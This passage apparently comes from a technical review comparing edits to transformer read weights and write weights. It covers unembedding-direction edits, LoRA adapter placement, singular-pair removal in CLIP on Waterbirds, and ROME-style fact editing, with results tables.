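Random directions at the same nominal strength changed the average by at most 0.02 nats. The edit raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0–11% on other text in the models with a recorded value. Directions taken directly from the unembedding therefore have a strong and fairly specific effect in most of these models, although the prediction subspace had little to do with how alignment changed their write weights.

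Mistral's tokenizer probably explains its result. It keeps only 19 of the 32 test words as single tokens, and the method needs single tokens to find the right unembedding vectors. When Ruscio and Thompson built a separate direction for each single-token word, the falls were between 1.5 and 5.4 nats. OLMo doesn't have this tokenizer problem, and its supervised version responded with a fall of 2.65 nats. Ruscio and Thompson also list preference-tuned versions of Mistral that barely responded. Preference tuning can't be the whole reason, since preference-tuned Llama and Tulu models did respond, so it isn't clear in advance which models the method will work on.

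A follow-up on four versions of Pythia-410M used a stricter control, in which the random edits changed the weights by the same total amount as the full-direction edit. The full direction lowered the target words by 3.8–4.1 nats, and the random edits by only 0.02–0.03. But the full-direction edit also raised perplexity on general text by 31–65%. To find the source of this damage, the follow-up split the direction into parts inside and outside the prediction subspace and rescaled each to length 1.

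| Write direction | Fall in target words (nats) | Perplexity compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Full direction | 3.8–4.1 | 1.31–1.65 times |
| Part inside the prediction subspace | 3.0–3.6 | 1.93–3.03 times |
| Part outside the prediction subspace | 1.3–1.5 | 1.00 times |

The part inside the prediction subspace doubles or triples perplexity, probably because the subspace's 50 directions affect the scores of many unrelated words. The part outside has a smaller effect on the targets but causes no measured increase in perplexity. The directions that the unembedding amplifies most are thus not necessarily the best ones for an edit, even when the aim is to change token scores. However, perplexity was measured on 16 short passages and excludes the target words, so an edit that made "Paris" less likely in sentences about Paris Hilton wouldn't count as damage.

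Ruscio and Thompson don't report a matching test on the read side, which would remove a direction for "France" from the read weights and measure the effect on "Paris". Their results show that editing along a readable write direction works, but not that editing along a readable read direction would work less well.

### Training one side at a time

An adapter comparison in the same study does treat the read and write sides alike. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weights and train an added matrix, which is a sum of a few rank-one edits. Ruscio and Thompson placed adapters on different groups of weights, gave each group the same number of trainable parameters, and trained them all on the same example answers.

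| Weights with adapters | Reduction in loss on new answers (nats) | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 0.205 | +0.4 to +0.5% |
| Value and MLP input | 0.250 | −0.5 to −0.6% |
| Attention output and MLP output | 0.244 | −0.3% |
| All of them | 0.248 | −0.5% |

Query and key adapters, which the study calls read-only, achieved 83% of the gain from adapting everything. Write-only adapters achieved the full gain, and so did adapters on the value and MLP input weights. Those weights also read from the residual stream, so the result doesn't show that editing write weights is generally better than editing read weights. Query and key adapters can change only where heads attend, not what the heads copy or what the MLPs do with it.

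The comparison used two training runs per group and measured only the loss on example answers, so it can't show which side is better for inserting a fact or removing a behaviour. In addition, an adapter on any matrix trains both the input and output halves of its edits, so even "write-only" adapters learn when to apply their edits based on the activations inside the component.

Editing the read weights and editing the write weights also change attention in later layers by about the same amount. Ruscio and Thompson chose one layer two thirds of the way up the model and removed half of the same unembedding-based direction from either its query and key weights or its write weights. They then measured the change in attention scores in later layers. The read edit changed them 0.93–0.97 times as much as the write edit in every model they tested. In the edited layer itself, only the read edit affected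 attention, because the write matrices act after the attention scores are computed.

The ratio is weaker evidence of equality than it seems, because the edits had the same direction and nominal strength but didn't necessarily change the weights by the same amount. Similar total changes in attention scores could also have quite different effects on the model's predictions. Still, there is no reason to avoid editing read weights out of concern that the change won't affect later layers.

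### Scaling singular pairs

An editor can also keep both halves of an existing pair and change only its strength. Gentile and colleagues did this in CLIP with the OV matrices they had translated into concepts. One test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which some birds appear against the wrong habitat, such as a seabird in a forest. CLIP tends to classify the bird by the background. A language model picked out the concept lists about backgrounds, and the researchers set the strengths of the corresponding pairs to zero.

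| Edit to CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| The same number of random pairs removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, using an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background pairs removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This is a large gain for an edit that required no training, and the random control shows that the labels matter. Strengthening the pairs relevant to a task and weakening the rest helped much less, raising accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures.

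Removing pairs related to nudity and violence was meant to make CLIP retrieve safe images and captions even for unsafe queries. The share of searches with the right safe match in the top ten rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The backgrounds in Waterbirds may be easier to isolate in a few pairs than everything that makes an image unsafe.

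Setting a pair's strength to zero removes both its read and write halves, so the gains can't be credited to the write half alone. But the labels came mainly from the write directions, so on Waterbirds a readable write direction was enough to choose a useful edit. Selecting the same number of pairs by their read labels would be a simple way to test whether those labels work equally well for choosing edits.

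Millidge and Black made the same kind of edit when they deleted the "fire" direction from a head in GPT-2 medium. This lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting the head's other pairs did, and deleting the "ice" pair raised that probability. But removing a pair from a single head or MLP was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour, because other components contribute to the same prediction.

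ROME can change an answer by editing a single MLP because it adds a vector, which can be long enough to outweigh everything the other layers write. Deleting a pair, by contrast, can remove only what one component was contributing. The deletions that had large effects covered more of the model, such as the unembedding edits, which applied to every layer.

### When the side matters

Editing read weights and editing write weights have different effects in practice because editors change only some of the components. If they changed every component, the choice would hardly matter. Removing a direction from everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding, means no component receives it, while removing it from everything that reads the stream, including the unembedding, means no component responds to it. The two edits produce the same model except for the normalisation before each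 read, including the final one, which depends on the length of the whole stream vector.

The advantage of using write weights for a partial edit is that an editor can predict much of the effect from the weights. The unembedding supplies a direction for any single-token word, and a write direction in the last layers acts on the token scores almost directly. This makes write weights suitable for goals such as making a model less likely to produce certain words. However, the edit suppresses those words in harmless contexts as well as the intended ones, and it can leave the underlying knowledge in place. Ruscio and Thompson caution that suppressing a continuation doesn't make what the model writes safe.

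Read weights are the better choice when the aim depends on context, such as stopping a model from using one kind of information in one kind of decision. In Waterbirds, the ideal edit would make CLIP ignore the forest when it identifies the bird, but not when someone asks about the forest. But a good read half has to exclude everything similar to its target. ROME needs statistics from Wikipedia text to do this, and a token list wouldn't be enough. There is also less evidence for editing read weights. The adapters show that read weights can learn new behaviour, but none of these studies removes a named read direction and then checks the model's answers.

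ROME's approach remains the most tested for changing individual facts. It edits a write matrix with an update whose read half is carefully chosen, so that neuron activations determine when the edit takes effect. It leaves the weights that read from the residual stream unchanged.

How much an edit damages other abilities also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three methods for removing knowledge, using the same data and varying only the model. Models with less overlap between their representations consistently lost the unwanted knowledge with less damage to their other abilities. If a model represents "Paris" and "Lyon" with very similar directions, it will be hard to change one without the other by editing either the read weights or the write weights.
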